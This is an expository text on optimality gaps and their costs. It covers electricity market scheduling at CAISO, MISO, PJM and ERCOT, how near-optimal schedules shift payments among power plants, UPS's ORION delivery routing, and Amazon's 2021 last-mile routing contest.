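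| CAISO, tightening the tolerance after April 2010 | $25 million | The tolerance alone |
| PJM, adding MIP to its real-time look-ahead in 2006 | $100 million | Better short-term planning as well as a better solver |
| Southwest Power Pool (SPP), planned changes announced in 2009 | $103 million | A new day-ahead market and other enhancements |

The SPP figure is very weak evidence of what optimality is worth. SPP, which runs the grid in a group of central states, planned to use MIP in a day-ahead market it did not yet have. A new market can save money by letting cheaper plants in one area replace expensive ones in another, and even a mediocre solver would achieve much of that saving. The same caution applies to MISO's estimate of $2.1 billion to $3.0 billion in savings from 2007 through 2010, because it covers MISO's markets as a whole.

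The second CAISO figure is the most useful one here because the market and the type of solver were the same before and after. It comes to about $68,000 a day, nearly as much as CAISO's estimated saving from adopting MIP. The PJM and Irish comparisons make this less surprising. A good LR program and a MIP solver that stops early can produce schedules of similar cost, so much of the benefit of MIP may appear only when the solver gets close to the optimum. CAISO obtained the second saving by changing a setting, which made runs longer.

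The figure is an estimate. The true saving may have been smaller if CAISO compared reported gaps instead of solving the same days at both tolerances.

CAISO later tracked its remaining gap in dollars, which avoids having to choose a base for the percentage. A chart in CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2012) plots the daily gap on a scale that ends at $50,000, under a heading that describes recent performance as good. If the gap stayed within that scale, it was at most about $18 million a year. Closing it entirely would then have saved less than the tighter tolerance had already saved, and probably much less.

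### MISO's 1,200 seconds

A tighter tolerance is useful only if the solver can reach it before the operator has to publish the schedule. MISO's rule for its 1,401 generating units gave the solver at most 1,200 seconds and required a gap of no more than 0.1 percent, according to *Day-ahead Market Clearing Software Performance Improvement* (Chen, Casto and colleagues, 2015).

On a small percentage of days, the solver ran out of time with a large gap remaining. These days had many binding transmission limits and many virtual bids, which are purely financial trades on the difference between day-ahead and real-time prices. Each transmission limit depends on the power entering or leaving the grid at a very large number of places, so it links thousands of variables and makes the linear programs slow to solve. Without transmission constraints, MISO's problems took only about 100 seconds, so the number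 of on-or-off decisions was not the only cause. Starting the solver from a better schedule did not reliably help.

MISO could solve most of these difficult cases by allowing more time, but in 2015 the solver run had to fit into a 4-hour window along with network checks and manual adjustments. The whole day-ahead process typically took 3 hours and 40 minutes. From 2012 to 2014 MISO published its results late 11 times, by about half an hour on average. Market participants were also asking for a 3-hour window, to give gas-fired plants more time to arrange their fuel.

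The tolerance affects some plants more than others. Chen and colleagues give the example of a small wind farm that offers its power at zero price. Leaving it off raises the total cost by much less than 0.1 percent, so the solver can stop with the wind farm idle, even though using it would be cheaper. MISO's staff spent a long time examining plants whose schedules looked unprofitable, partly because the owners might dispute the results. The engineers therefore tested a final polishing step that keeps the schedules of the clearly profitable plants fixed and solves again for the others, about 100 to 200 plants.

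By 2019 MISO had cut the day-ahead process from 4 hours to 3, partly through a better formulation introduced in 2017. Chen (2019), in *MISO R&D on Improving the Efficiency of Market Clearing Software*, reported that some cases still stopped at time limits of 1,200 to 1,800 seconds. In one example with three rounds of network checks, the solver took 1,752 seconds in total and the checks took 2,744, so a faster solver alone would not have made the run short. MISO and its partners were developing software that checks the network while the solver is still searching. It was already more than four times as fast on medium and hard problems, and they were aiming for ten times.

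More detailed models can offset such gains. Chen used 99 sample days to test a version that represents the different ways of running a combined-cycle plant. It took 1.91 times as long to solve as the production model, and in four cases the optimality gap was still 99 percent after 1,800 seconds. Running four solver configurations in parallel and taking the first to finish, or the best solution at the time limit if none had finished, reduced the solve time to 1.12 times that of the production model and removed the large gaps.

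Batteries push solve times up for similar reasons. A battery can sell at 6 p.m. only what it stored earlier, so the solver must schedule the hours together, and it may need yes-or-no variables to prevent a battery from charging and discharging at once. Pumped-storage plants, which store energy by pumping water uphill, link the hours in the same way, and MISO's model lets each one generate, pump or stay offline. Many small batteries are harder to schedule than a few large ones. Chen warned that a solver may make poor on-or-off decisions for small resources, because each is worth less than the optimality gap. Modeling them with continuous variables avoids those decisions, but the additional data can still slow the solver down.

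### What a tenth of a percent is worth at PJM

PJM's wholesale electricity cost about $67 billion in 2025, and about 60 percent of that, or $40 billion, was for energy. Most of the rest paid for capacity and transmission, which the daily schedule does not change. A 0.1 percent gap on the energy part is $40 million a year.

This is only a rough ceiling on what tighter solutions could save. The $40 billion is what buyers pay at market prices, and the most expensive plant needed in an hour tends to set the price for every plant. A nuclear plant with low running costs receives the same price as a gas plant at the same location. The cost of generation, which the solver can reduce, is therefore well below $40 billion. Some owners also decide for themselves when their plants run, and the solver can't change those decisions.

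The true loss is also often much smaller than the tolerance. In tests on a small power system, stopping at a tolerance of 1 percent raised costs by at most about 0.4 percent. If the same ratio held at PJM, the loss would be at most $16 million a year. That is a guess, because one plant makes up a much larger share of the cost on a small system than on PJM's.

The $40 million could also be too low, because PJM applies its day-ahead tolerance to an objective that includes buyers' bids. When those bids are worth much more than the power costs to generate, as in the example with $800 million in bids, 0.1 percent of the objective can exceed 0.1 percent of generation cost. The $40 million therefore indicates the order of magnitude and is not a proven limit.

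Some of any saving would also disappear the next day, because the day-ahead schedule relies on forecasts and PJM changes it when a plant fails or demand exceeds the forecast. Virtual bids add to the uncertainty. They count toward the day-ahead objective but deliver no electricity, so an improvement in their value doesn't save any fuel.

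## Power plant scheduling: who is paid when near-equal schedules differ

When one utility owned all the plants in a region, a schedule 0.1 percent worse than the best one only raised its costs by 0.1 percent. In a market with many owners, the choice between two schedules with nearly equal total costs also decides whose plants run and what price every plant receives, so it can greatly change the income of individual plants.

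### Two plants that nearly tie

In an example with invented numbers, demand is 1,000 MW for one hour. A group of plants supplies 950 MW at a running cost of $20 per megawatt-hour, and the operator must start one more plant for the last 50 MW. Plant X costs $1,010 to start and $30 per megawatt-hour to run. Plant Y costs nothing to start and $50 per megawatt-hour to run. Each can produce up to 60 MW.

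The operator usually sets the price by holding the on-or-off decisions fixed and calculating what one more megawatt-hour would cost. The cheap plants are already at full output, so the extra energy would come from whichever plant the operator has started.

| | Schedule with X | Schedule with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of generation | $21,510 | $21,500 |
| Price per megawatt-hour | $30 | $50 |
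| Buyers pay for energy | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit of the cheap plants | $9,500 | $28,500 |
| Profit of the plant started | −$1,010 | $0 |

The schedule with Y is optimal. The schedule with X costs $10 more, or 0.05 percent, which is within PJM's day-ahead tolerance of 0.1 percent, so a solver could stop at either. With X, the cheap plants earn $19,000 less, although they produce the same amount in both schedules.

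Plant X loses $1,010 by following the operator's instructions. To prevent such losses, most U.S. system operators add a make-whole payment, which covers any offered costs that a plant's market revenue over the day does not. Buyers then pay $31,010 in total, and plant X breaks even, as it would have if it had stayed off. The cheap plants get no make-whole payment because they were already profitable.

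### The New England experiments

Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997), in *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, raised this problem by simulating a week of scheduling for 17 units, based on data from the Pacific Gas and Electric Company in California. They used Lagrangian relaxation (LR), the price-adjustment method that came before MIP, and found that schedules with almost the same total cost gave individual units very different profits. A companion paper, *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Oren, Svoboda and Johnson, 1997), reported that the effect was especially harmful for marginal plants, which often set the price.

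Johnson and colleagues also warned that if owners know their profits depend on details of the software, they may gain by misstating their costs or operating limits. The operator would then be optimizing with false data, and could choose a schedule much further from the true optimum than the reported gap indicates.

A decade later, MIP solvers could find the exact optimum for a much larger system, at least in a simplified model. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, used one day's offers from 276 New England units. Their model left out transmission limits and gave each unit a constant running cost. The optimal schedule cost $8,074,003. They also produced eleven LR schedules by varying how quickly the algorithm adjusted its prices. These cost 0.53 to 1.82 percent more than the optimum, or about $43,000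 to $147,000.

Depending on the schedule, between 109 and 141 units earned a different payoff than they would have under the optimal schedule. Payoff here means revenue minus the costs stated in the unit's offer, which may differ from its true costs. The number of units affected did not closely track how far a schedule was from the optimum. The schedule that affected 141 units was 1.21 percent worse than the optimum, while the schedule with the largest gap, 1.82 percent, affected 128.

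Some payoffs changed because LR started a unit that the optimal schedule left off. One such unit lost as much as $13,716 because it ran too little to recover its start-up cost. Other payoffs changed only because the price did. In hour 19, the price was more than $45 per megawatt-hour higher in all eleven LR schedules than in the optimal one. Another unit sold much of its energy in that hour, so it made a profit instead of a loss, even though its output in most of the LR runs was the same as in the optimal schedule.

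Including make-whole payments, buyers also paid an average of about $360,000 more under the LR schedules than under the optimal one, although the power cost only about $102,000 more to generate. Most of the extra money went to the plants as profit.

SEM-O saw a similar imbalance in Ireland's market when it compared LR with MIP. MIP saved an average of about €35,000 on days when it lowered production costs, but added an average of about €500,000 to consumer costs on days when it raised them. SEM-O chose some test days for their unusual prices, so these figures may overstate the effect on an ordinary day. MIP lowered consumer costs in 10 of 13 later runs, and SEM-O concluded that neither method could guarantee lower prices.

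### Stopping a branch-and-bound run early

Always running a MIP solver to the optimum would remove the problem, but operators usually have to stop it sooner. Sioshansi and colleagues recorded each incumbent that CPLEX found on its way to the optimum, to see what schedules operators would get by stopping early.

In the simplified model, the first of five incumbent schedules cost only $398, or 0.005 percent, more than the optimum. Yet it set a price of $114.95 per megawatt-hour in hour 11, compared with $59.72 in the optimal schedule. The researchers also report that, with make-whole payments, this schedule changed no unit's payoff by more than $0.02 per megawatt-hour. That is hard to reconcile with the price error, because plants sold about 12,500 megawatt-hours in an average hour, and at that volume a price $55 too high would raise their sales revenue by nearly $700,000.

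Two units in this test had submitted identical offers, and both ran in the optimal schedule. In each of the five earlier schedules, the solver ran one and left the other off. Running meant a loss of about $91 per megawatt-hour before any make-whole payment, so the unit left off did better for reasons its owner could not have influenced.

The researchers then solved a fuller version of New England's problem, with buyers' bids, virtual bids, several kinds of reserve and a transmission network. The solver found 38 schedules before it reached the optimum, whose total benefit to buyers and sellers was $10,873,267. The table gives six of the 38, with make-whole payments included. Payoff changes are absolute differences from the optimal schedule, per megawatt-hour.

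| Schedule | Benefit lost | Gap to optimum | Average payoff change | Largest payoff change | Largest price error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $130,141 | 1.2% | $0.44 | $3.07 | 7.1% |
| 17 | $13,987 | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 | 7.2% |
| 20 | $6,768 | 0.06% | $0.20 | $5.61 | 5.0% |
| 31 | $306 | 0.003% | $0.01 | $0.73 | 0.5% |
| 34 | $111 | 0.001% | $0.26 | $1.08 | 4.6% |
| 38 | $0.09 | Almost zero | $0.01 | $0.07 | 1.4% |

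Sioshansi and colleagues conclude that a smaller gap does not guarantee fairer payments. In their figures, schedule 34 was closer to the optimum than schedule 31, but its average payoff change was 26 times as large. Payoff changes did generally shrink as the gap closed. Schedules 3 to 12, with gaps of 0.3 to 0.75 percent, had average payoff changes of $0.59 to $0.76, and no later schedule exceeded $0.27.

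### Differences over a year

If the solver's choice of schedule raises a plant's earnings on one day and lowers them on the next, the differences could cancel out. Sioshansi and Tignor tested this by scheduling the New England system for all of 2005 at each of their four tolerances, from 1 percent down to zero. They had offers for only one day and reused them for the whole year, so the results are illustrative and do not show what any real plant earned.

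The differences did not cancel out over the year. One plant earned $8.1 million under the optimal schedules, $7.3 million at a tolerance of 1 percent, $13.9 million at 0.01 percent and $9.2 million at 0.0001 percent. Tightening the tolerance from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would have nearly doubled its income and moved it much further from the $8.1 million. At 0.0001 percent, the average change across all plants was only $63, but one plant still gained about $1.1 million and another lost about the same. Sioshansi and Tignor say the differences persist because start-up costs and minimum running times make a plant that runs today more likely to run tomorrow.

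A single hour could account for much of the yearly difference in a plant's earnings. On 16 September, one plant produced almost the same amount of energy under the 0.01 percent tolerance as under the optimal schedule but earned $234,000 less, which was more than half of its shortfall for the year. In hour 15, the price at its location was $502 per megawatt-hour in the optimal schedule and $60 in the other. The optimal schedule had started a plant with low fixed costs and high running costs, like plant Y in the example, and that plant set the price.

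### Make-whole payments and other pricing rules

Make-whole payments reduce these differences for plants near the margin. In the comparison with LR schedules, the payments lowered the average change in a unit's daily payoff from a range of $1,261 to $1,806 to a range of $845 to $1,225. They did not affect the largest changes, which ranged from $23,556 to $33,641, because those units were earning more than under the optimal schedule and make-whole payments only cover losses. Even with the payments, the average change was larger for the schedule with the smallest gap ($973) than for the one with the largest gap ($845).

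The payments can also tempt owners to distort their offers. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs) gives the example of the bank JP Morgan, whose conduct in California's market led to a $410 million settlement.

Eldridge and colleagues argue that the instability comes largely from the pricing rule. Earlier studies fixed the on-or-off decisions before calculating prices, so every change of schedule could change the prices. The operator can instead calculate prices from a relaxation in which any plant may be partly on, so that prices don't depend on the chosen schedule.

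In the example, the relaxation would run plant X at five sixths of its capacity and count five sixths of its start-up cost. Each megawatt-hour from X then costs $46.83, less than Y's $50, so the price is $46.83 whether the operator starts X or Y. The cheap plants earn the same in both cases. Whichever of X and Y starts needs a small make-whole payment, and the buyers' total bill differs by $10, the difference in generation cost.

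Eldridge and colleagues proved that rules of this kind limit how much money a near-optimal schedule can move between participants, and that the limit becomes small when the relaxation closely matches the real problem. Their tests included four cases as large as a system operator's. Relaxing only the plants that the chosen schedule had started did not limit the money moved in the same way, and the amounts were still large.

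The drawback is that the price no longer equals the cost of one more megawatt-hour. With X running, another megawatt-hour costs $30 to produce, but buyers see a price of $46.83 and may use less than they should. PJM has used a limited form of relaxed pricing for fast-starting plants since 2021. Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM's markets, objects to it on these grounds in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

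### ERCOT tightens its tolerance

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, ran into a version of this problem when it opened a new real-time market. The new design added yes-or-no variables to the dispatch problem, which ERCOT solves with CPLEX. According to ERCOT's *Tuning of Optimization Solver Configurations for SCED under RTC+B* (2026), in some intervals certain plants and other resources did not receive the dispatch or reserve awards that would have earned them the most, even though their own limits allowed those awards. Reserve prices sometimes did not match the size of the shortage, typically by a few megawatts. In rare cases, a transmission limit had a price although the line had spare capacity.

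ERCOT and its software vendor ruled out a software error and traced the results to the solver's settings and possible weaknesses in its algorithm. On 8 January 2026, ERCOT cut the relative gap tolerance from 0.01 percent to 0.00001 percent. For a hypothetical objective of $1 million in one interval, the old tolerance would allow a loss of up to $100 and the new one up to 10 cents. A $100 loss is trivial for Texas but may be a large part of what a small battery could earn in that interval.

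On the same day, ERCOT replaced the barrier method, which approaches the optimum through the interior of the set of possible solutions, with the primal simplex method, which moves along the set's edges from corner to corner. The transmission prices suggest that this change mattered. Extra capacity on a line that is not full saves nothing, so its price is zero in an exact solution. A positive price on such a line suggests that the continuous part of the problem was solved imprecisely, which is a separate fault from stopping the search over yes-or-no decisions too early.

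None of the known problems appeared in tests with the new settings. ERCOT made both changes together, so its experience does not show how much the tighter tolerance contributed. ERCOT reported that the simplex method significantly improved results in test cases, but when it published its account it was still investigating why the barrier method had failed. It did not estimate the money involved.

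### PJM's regulation market

A tighter tolerance cannot correct a mistake in the model itself. On 1 October 2025, PJM launched a redesigned market for regulation, a service in which plants and batteries continually adjust their output to keep supply and demand in balance. The new software wrongly assumed that a plant which had used its ramping ability for regulation in one half-hour could not use it in the next. As a result, coal and gas plants often dropped out after a single half-hour, which reduced supply and raised the price.

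PJM corrected the software on 23 October. According to Monitoring Analytics, the daily price averaged $166 per megawatt from 1 to 23 October and $77 for the rest of the month. The $77 is a better comparison than the roughly $42 typical of the first nine months, because the redesign moved certain costs into the price and was expected to raise it somewhat. Payments for regulation totaled $60.1 million in October and $30.7 million in November. The error therefore cost buyers about $30 million in three weeks, although changes in fuel prices and demand may explain part of the difference.

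A solver could have reached a gap of zero on every one of those half-hours, but its schedule would have been the best one under a false assumption about what the plants could do. PJM could not have detected that error from the reported gap.

### When a small gap matters to participants

Under the usual pricing rule, the change in payments between near-equal schedules depends on how much energy sells at the price the last plant sets, and the optimality gap does not limit it. In the example, $10 of extra cost changed payments by $19,000 because 950 MW of other plants received the new price. The effect would be smaller for plants that sell most of their output under fixed-price contracts, since the daily price affects only the rest.

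Peaking plants are the most exposed to differences between near-equal schedules. They run for only a few hours a year, often on hot summer days when the operator must choose between starting one of them briefly and starting a slower plant earlier in the day. If the operator chooses the slower plant just once, a peaking plant can lose much of its annual income. Sioshansi and Tignor found that payoffs varied more for plants with short minimum running times and fast ramps, and that the daily differences were largest in summer. An investor who cannot predict this income may decide not to build a peaking plant, even where the grid needs one.

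Price differences also depend on location. In the New England study, Connecticut often could not import enough cheap power because its transmission lines were full. The congestion part of the price there differed by up to $436 per megawatt-hour between near-optimal and optimal schedules, compared with at most $33 in the other zones.

Pricing errors are smaller when buyers respond to prices. When Sioshansi and Tignor assumed that a 10 percent price increase would cut demand by 1 percent, the largest error in the system-wide energy price fell from $130 to $26 per megawatt-hour. But the remaining errors cause real waste, because an excessive price makes buyers give up electricity that is worth more to them than it would cost to produce. If demand were fixed, a wrong price would only move money between buyers and sellers.

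## UPS delivery routes: large savings from deliberately imperfect routes

A delivery driver has to find each package in the van, look for parking, and judge whether the next stop on the list makes sense. The parcel carrier UPS learned how much this matters when it built ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), the software that gives its 55,000 U.S. drivers the order in which to serve their customers. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes a first version that looked for the cheapest route and failed. The second version stayed close to routes that drivers already knew, and UPS expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year.

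### The base route

Since the 1970s, UPS had planned its drivers' work by dividing the area around each local depot into loops. An engineer arranged the streets of each loop into one continuous path, called the base route, with a morning part and an afternoon part. A base route usually held enough work for three to five vans, and a planner gave each van a section of both parts. The same base route stayed in use for two years or more.

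Loaders also followed the base route, filling the shelves in roughly its order so that drivers could find packages quickly. But the base route covered every street in the loop, including those with no deliveries that day, and did not account for delivery deadlines. UPS therefore taught drivers to adjust the order using their own judgment.

In 2003 UPS began computerizing this system. New labels showed the van and shelf for each package, and a handheld device listed the day's deliveries in base-route order. UPS estimated that by 2011 these changes had cut its driving by 85 million miles a year. Only 268 drivers were using ORION by then, and UPS counts ORION's savings separately.

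### The first version

UPS left its planners to decide which van carries each package, and set out to optimize the order in which each driver makes deliveries. This is a version of the traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest route that visits every place on a list, with the added rule that the driver must reach some customers within set hours. A typical UPS driver makes 140 to 160 stops.

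The researchers found that an exact integer program would take too long to solve, so they wrote a heuristic based on local search, which starts with a complete route and keeps making small changes that improve it. Early lab tests showed savings, so a team tried the method on the road. A tablet downloaded the stops of a real route and put them in order. The team followed that order by car, recalculating whenever a delay would make them miss a deadline.

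After several months the team concluded that drivers could not use the routes. UPS stopped the tests and gave the project 12 months to prove itself or close.

The software changed the order of stops from day to day, so drivers could not rely on habits such as avoiding a school when classes end. It also ignored how loaders had filled the van, so drivers took longer to find packages. Business customers expected their deliveries early, but the software left some until late in the day, when drivers were due back at the same addresses for pickups. The maps also put some customers in the wrong place.

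The software's cost formula included none of this, so a better solver would have found routes that were cheaper according to the formula but just as hard to drive.

### Tying each stop to a range of positions

The team went back to a single route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. They corrected its map, collected several days of delivery data and built routes by hand to work out what made a route good. UPS had been delivering packages for about a century but had few written rules about this. The researchers treated the task as a traveling salesman problem, while the industrial engineers judged each route by UPS's existing methods. Their disagreements stalled the work for a time. After months of building routes together, they decided to put the base route into the model.

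UPS used past deliveries to work out a range of positions in the route for each customer. Even a driver who follows the base route exactly may reach the same customer third on one day and tenth on another, because the number of earlier stops varies, so that customer's range could run from 3 to 10. Planners can change the ranges, for example before Christmas, when vans are so full that drivers may need to follow the base route closely.

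A route may leave these ranges, but it pays a penalty for doing so. In slightly simplified notation, the second version of the problem is:

minimize the sum of c_ij · x_ij + w · W_k + a_k · L_k + b_k · E_k + d_k · F_k,

added up over all customers k and all pairs of stops i and j.

Here x_ij is 1 if the driver goes directly from stop i to stop j, and c_ij is the cost, in driver time and mileage, of serving i and then driving to j. W_k is the time the driver spends waiting for customer k's delivery period to begin, and L_k is how late the driver arrives. E_k is how many positions too early customer k comes in the route, and F_k is how many positions too late. The costs per unit of W_k, L_k, E_k and F_k are w, a_k, b_k and d_k, respectively.

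Two constraints connect the penalties to the route. If customer k's range runs from low_k to high_k, and the driver serves it at position p_k, then

p_k + E_k ≥ low_k and p_k − F_k ≤ high_k.

If the customer with a range of 3 to 10 is 14th on the route, F_k must be at least 4. The solver sets it to exactly 4, because a larger value would only add to the cost. Lateness works the same way, with clock times instead of positions.

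The table compares two possible routes for the same van, using invented numbers.

| Cost | Shorter route | Familiar route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving and serving customers | $520 | $526 |
| Waiting | 5 minutes at $1.00: $5 | $0 |
| Lateness | $0 | 2 minutes at $1.50: $3 |
| Positions too early | 10 at $0.30: $3 | $0 |
| Positions too late | 20 at $0.30: $6 | $0 |
| Total | $534 | $529 |

The familiar route has the lower total even though it costs $6 more to drive. If the penalty were 10 cents per position, the shorter route would total $528, a dollar less than the familiar one. The penalties therefore set how much extra driving UPS accepts in return for a familiar route.

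Left turns and zigzagging between the two sides of a busy street make accidents more likely, so the team raised c_ij, the cost of going from one stop to another, wherever the trip would involve one of these moves. UPS drivers learn to finish one side of a busy street before starting the other, and the higher costs steer ORION toward the same pattern.

Because of these additions, the objective no longer measures the money UPS spends. Part of a 1 percent optimality gap could come from penalties for unfamiliar positions or left turns, so the gap would not mean that UPS was overspending by 1 percent.

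In October 2007 the team took UPS's vice president for industrial engineering on a demonstration ride. He stopped it midway to ask whether UPS had been telling drivers to do the wrong thing for years and rewarding them for it. Tests followed with about 20 drivers at a depot in York, Pennsylvania, and then at ten other sites. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive (2013), UPS challenged senior drivers at these sites to "beat the computer", which helped the team find business rules missing from the software.

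### Why the software had to be fast

UPS knows the full list of a driver's stops only once the van is fully loaded, and the driver leaves right after that. Holland and colleagues estimate that one unproductive minute per driver per day would cost UPS $15 million a year. They concluded that the routing software had to be extremely fast, and found no published method that met their needs.

In 2016 Jack Levis, the UPS director who led the project, gave a nearly identical figure of $14.6 million for one minute per driver per day. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that he valued driving one mile less per driver per day at $50 million a year. By these figures, if drivers had to wait one more minute for a better route to be computed, the route would need to be at least 0.3 miles shorter to pay for the wait.

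UPS does much of the route planning before the wait begins, during the four hours or so it takes to load the vans. Once every minute, ORION calculates a new route from scratch for each van, using the packages loaded so far. The system can handle 30,000 routes a minute on 168 servers with 16 cores each, or about 5 seconds of one core's time per route.

Holland and colleagues describe ORION as a heuristic that combines several search methods, and UPS keeps the details secret. Dataconomy (2014) reported that ORION analyzes 200,000 possible routes and finds "the optimal journey" in three seconds. The running time is plausible, but "optimal" is wrong. A van with 120 stops can visit them in more than 10^198 different orders, so comparing 200,000 of them can't show that no other order is better.

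### Checking the savings

UPS spent about $295 million developing and deploying ORION. It expected the full system to cut driving by 100 million miles a year and save $300 million to $400 million, mostly in driver time and fuel.

Holland and colleagues give 55,000 drivers and 250 working days a year, or 13.75 million driver-days. Saving 100 million miles a year therefore means saving about 7.3 miles per driver per day. At $50 million a year for each of those daily miles, the saving is worth $364 million, well within the expected range.

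The values of a mile and a minute are also consistent with each other. Spread over 13.75 million driver-days, $50 million is $3.64 per mile and $15 million is $1.09 per minute, so a mile is worth about as much as 3.3 minutes. A van takes that long to drive a mile at 18 miles per hour, a plausible speed on local streets, so most of the value of a shorter route probably comes from the driver's time.

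All of these figures come from UPS, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent. FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25* (2018) gives the average reduction as 6 to 8 miles a day. Multiplying that by $50 million gives exactly $300 million to $400 million, which may be how UPS calculated its range.

The savings UPS recorded before the rollout was complete are a somewhat better check. ORION had saved $320 million by the end of 2015. Adding up the drivers who used it in each year from 2008 to 2015 gives about 68,000 driver-years, or $4,700 for each. The forecast for the full system works out to $5,500 to $7,300 per driver per year. Many drivers started partway through a year, so the true saving per full year was higher than $4,700. A finance group outside the project verified UPS's estimates.

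Some of the savings came from things other than better sequencing. Depots kept improving in their second year with ORION because planners could estimate more accurately how long each driver's work would take, and so could divide packages among vans more evenly and redesign the base routes. UPS also had to correct its maps and work data before it could use ORION. This took about six working days per route, or 330,000 days for all 55,000 routes.

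### How close the routes are to the best ones

ORION's savings are measured against the routes that drivers chose themselves. Holland and colleagues attribute the savings to fewer return trips to the same customer or neighborhood, and to small departures from the base route that are, on average, better than the drivers' own. In one example, ORION cut 30 miles from a route, mainly by visiting two neighborhoods once instead of twice.

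UPS has not published an optimality gap for ORION. Like American Airlines' TRIP program, ORION uses local search, which produces no lower bound, so UPS could not have calculated the gap from ORION's normal runs alone. The 7.3-mile saving doesn't show whether drivers could save another tenth of a mile or another five miles.

If the average route is 60 miles long and ORION's routes are 1 percent longer than necessary, each driver travels an extra 0.6 miles a day. Eliminating that excess would save UPS $30 million a year, about a twelfth of what ORION already saves, but only if drivers followed the better routes exactly.

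Drivers do not always follow ORION's routes, and UPS does not require them to. Levis told Transport Topics that the company encourages drivers to depart from ORION's order when they see an improvement, for example by making an extra stop when they are ahead of schedule. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that ORION misses things a person would easily notice and that some drivers do better than it does. They attribute this partly to gaps in their data and partly to people's ability to use subjective judgment. A small percentage of drivers and managers still disliked the system.

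### Later versions

The version of ORION that produced these savings set each driver's order of stops in the morning and did not change it during the day. In 2018 UPS added turn-by-turn directions, which help drivers find entrances and loading points that are not at the street address. In January 2020 UPS announced a version that recalculates routes during the day as conditions and customers' requests change.

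Supply Chain Dive reported from UPS's 2021 investor day that this version, called dynamic ORION, had cut another two to four miles per driver. It was already running on 97 percent of the vans that used ORION. At $50 million per mile, the improvement would be worth $100 million to $200 million a year if it reached all 55,000 drivers. The $50 million figure predates 2021, so the savings may have been larger after wages and fuel prices rose.

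Dynamic ORION achieved this gain by replacing the guesses behind the morning route, about traffic and the day's pickups, with newer information, not by solving the old problem more exactly. Even the best possible route for those guesses can be a poor one by the afternoon.

ORION also took the planners' choice of van for each package as fixed. Levis said in an interview with the mapping company Esri that UPS was working on having ORION choose the van too. Airlines found that relaxing the limits one planning stage places on the next can save more than perfecting a single stage. The same may be true at UPS, because a driver with badly grouped packages has a long day whatever order they are delivered in.

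### Amazon's contest to copy its drivers

UPS has not published how much longer its familiar routes are than the shortest ones. Amazon has released data that allow a similar comparison for its own drivers, through a 2021 contest with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

Amazon gave contestants the records of 6,112 delivery routes driven in 2018 in Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston, and kept 3,072 more for judging. According to *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022), the 6,112 routes averaged 148 stops and 8.1 hours, including 3.6 hours of driving. Each record lists the stops, the packages, the average travel time between each pair of stops, and the order the driver followed. Amazon also rated each route as high, medium or low quality.

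The contestants had to predict the order of stops that experienced drivers had chosen on routes Amazon rated highly, rather than find the shortest routes, in the hope that software could learn what those drivers know. Amazon already gave its drivers computed routes, but drivers often departed from them because they knew where to park, when traffic was bad and which stops went well together.

The winning team, Cook, Held and Helsgaun, were specialists in the traveling salesman problem. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), they first calculated the shortest possible routes for 1,107 of the highly rated records in which the driver had not needed to return to any stop. The table shows the average driving time and the contest score, which measures the difference from the driver's order, with zero being a perfect match.

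| Order of stops | Average driving time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Not reported | 0.915 |
| Shortest route | 181 minutes | 0.070 |
| Shortest route that finishes each zone before the next | 187 minutes | 0.049 |
| Driver's own | 204 minutes | 0 |

The drivers' routes were 12.9 percent longer than the shortest ones, a difference of about 23 minutes a day. This gap is much larger than the ones airlines and grid operators accept. But the shortest routes were calculated from average travel times and leave out parking, sorting and the search for packages. Some of the extra driving probably saved time at the stops, which took up more of the day than driving did, so the drivers were not necessarily wasting 23 minutes.

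Amazon divides its delivery areas into small zones, and about 6 of the 23 minutes come from drivers' habit of finishing all the stops in one zone before moving to the next. Cook and colleagues note that patterns like this arise wherever parcels travel in bags or carts, so a driver who finishes a zone may be emptying one bag before opening another. The other 17 minutes could reflect drivers' knowledge, mistakes, or features of Amazon's planning software.

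The team then added rules to their solver until its routes resembled the drivers'. They noticed that drivers moved through zones in a regular pattern, for example going up one row of zones and back down the next. They also looked up the past route that shared the most zones with the new one and took rules from it about which zones should come first. Like UPS, they let the solver break the rules but penalized it for doing so.

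Their entry won $100,000 with a score of 0.0248 on the routes Amazon had held back. A team from MIT came second with 0.0353, and a third team scored 0.0391. *Just Passing Through*, a web page about the contest by Cook, Held and Helsgaun, reports that the fifth to ninth teams all scored between 0.048 and 0.051.

More computing time helped the winners only up to a point. With an improved version of their code, the average score on the 1,107 routes fell from 0.0249 after a tenth of a second to 0.0200 after half a second, and was still 0.0200 after five seconds. By then the solver was following the rules about as well as it could, and the remaining differences came from things drivers did that the rules did not describe. Adding the customers' delivery deadlines made the solver's routes match the drivers' less closely. The drivers had missed 647 deadlines on these routes.

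The solver was also accurate on the plain problem of finding the shortest route, coming within 0.004 percent of the optimum in one second. The team's exact method took an average of 142 seconds. If every UPS driver had to wait that long, the delay would cost about $35 million a year, based on UPS's own figure for the cost of a minute. An exact method built for speed would take less time, but on problems of this kind its routes would be barely shorter than the solver's.

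Amazon did not send drivers out on the routes predicted in the contest, so a good score does not show that those routes would have been quicker or cheaper than the ones its software already produced. Amazon also did not reveal the routes it had originally proposed to the drivers. Cook and colleagues write that they cannot tell how much of their success came from copying drivers and how much from copying Amazon's planning process.

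In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same data to estimate what drivers care about. They used inverse optimization, which infers the costs that would make people's choices optimal. They estimated from the data how much to reward routes for keeping to each group of neighboring zones, then adjusted the cost of travel between individual zones.

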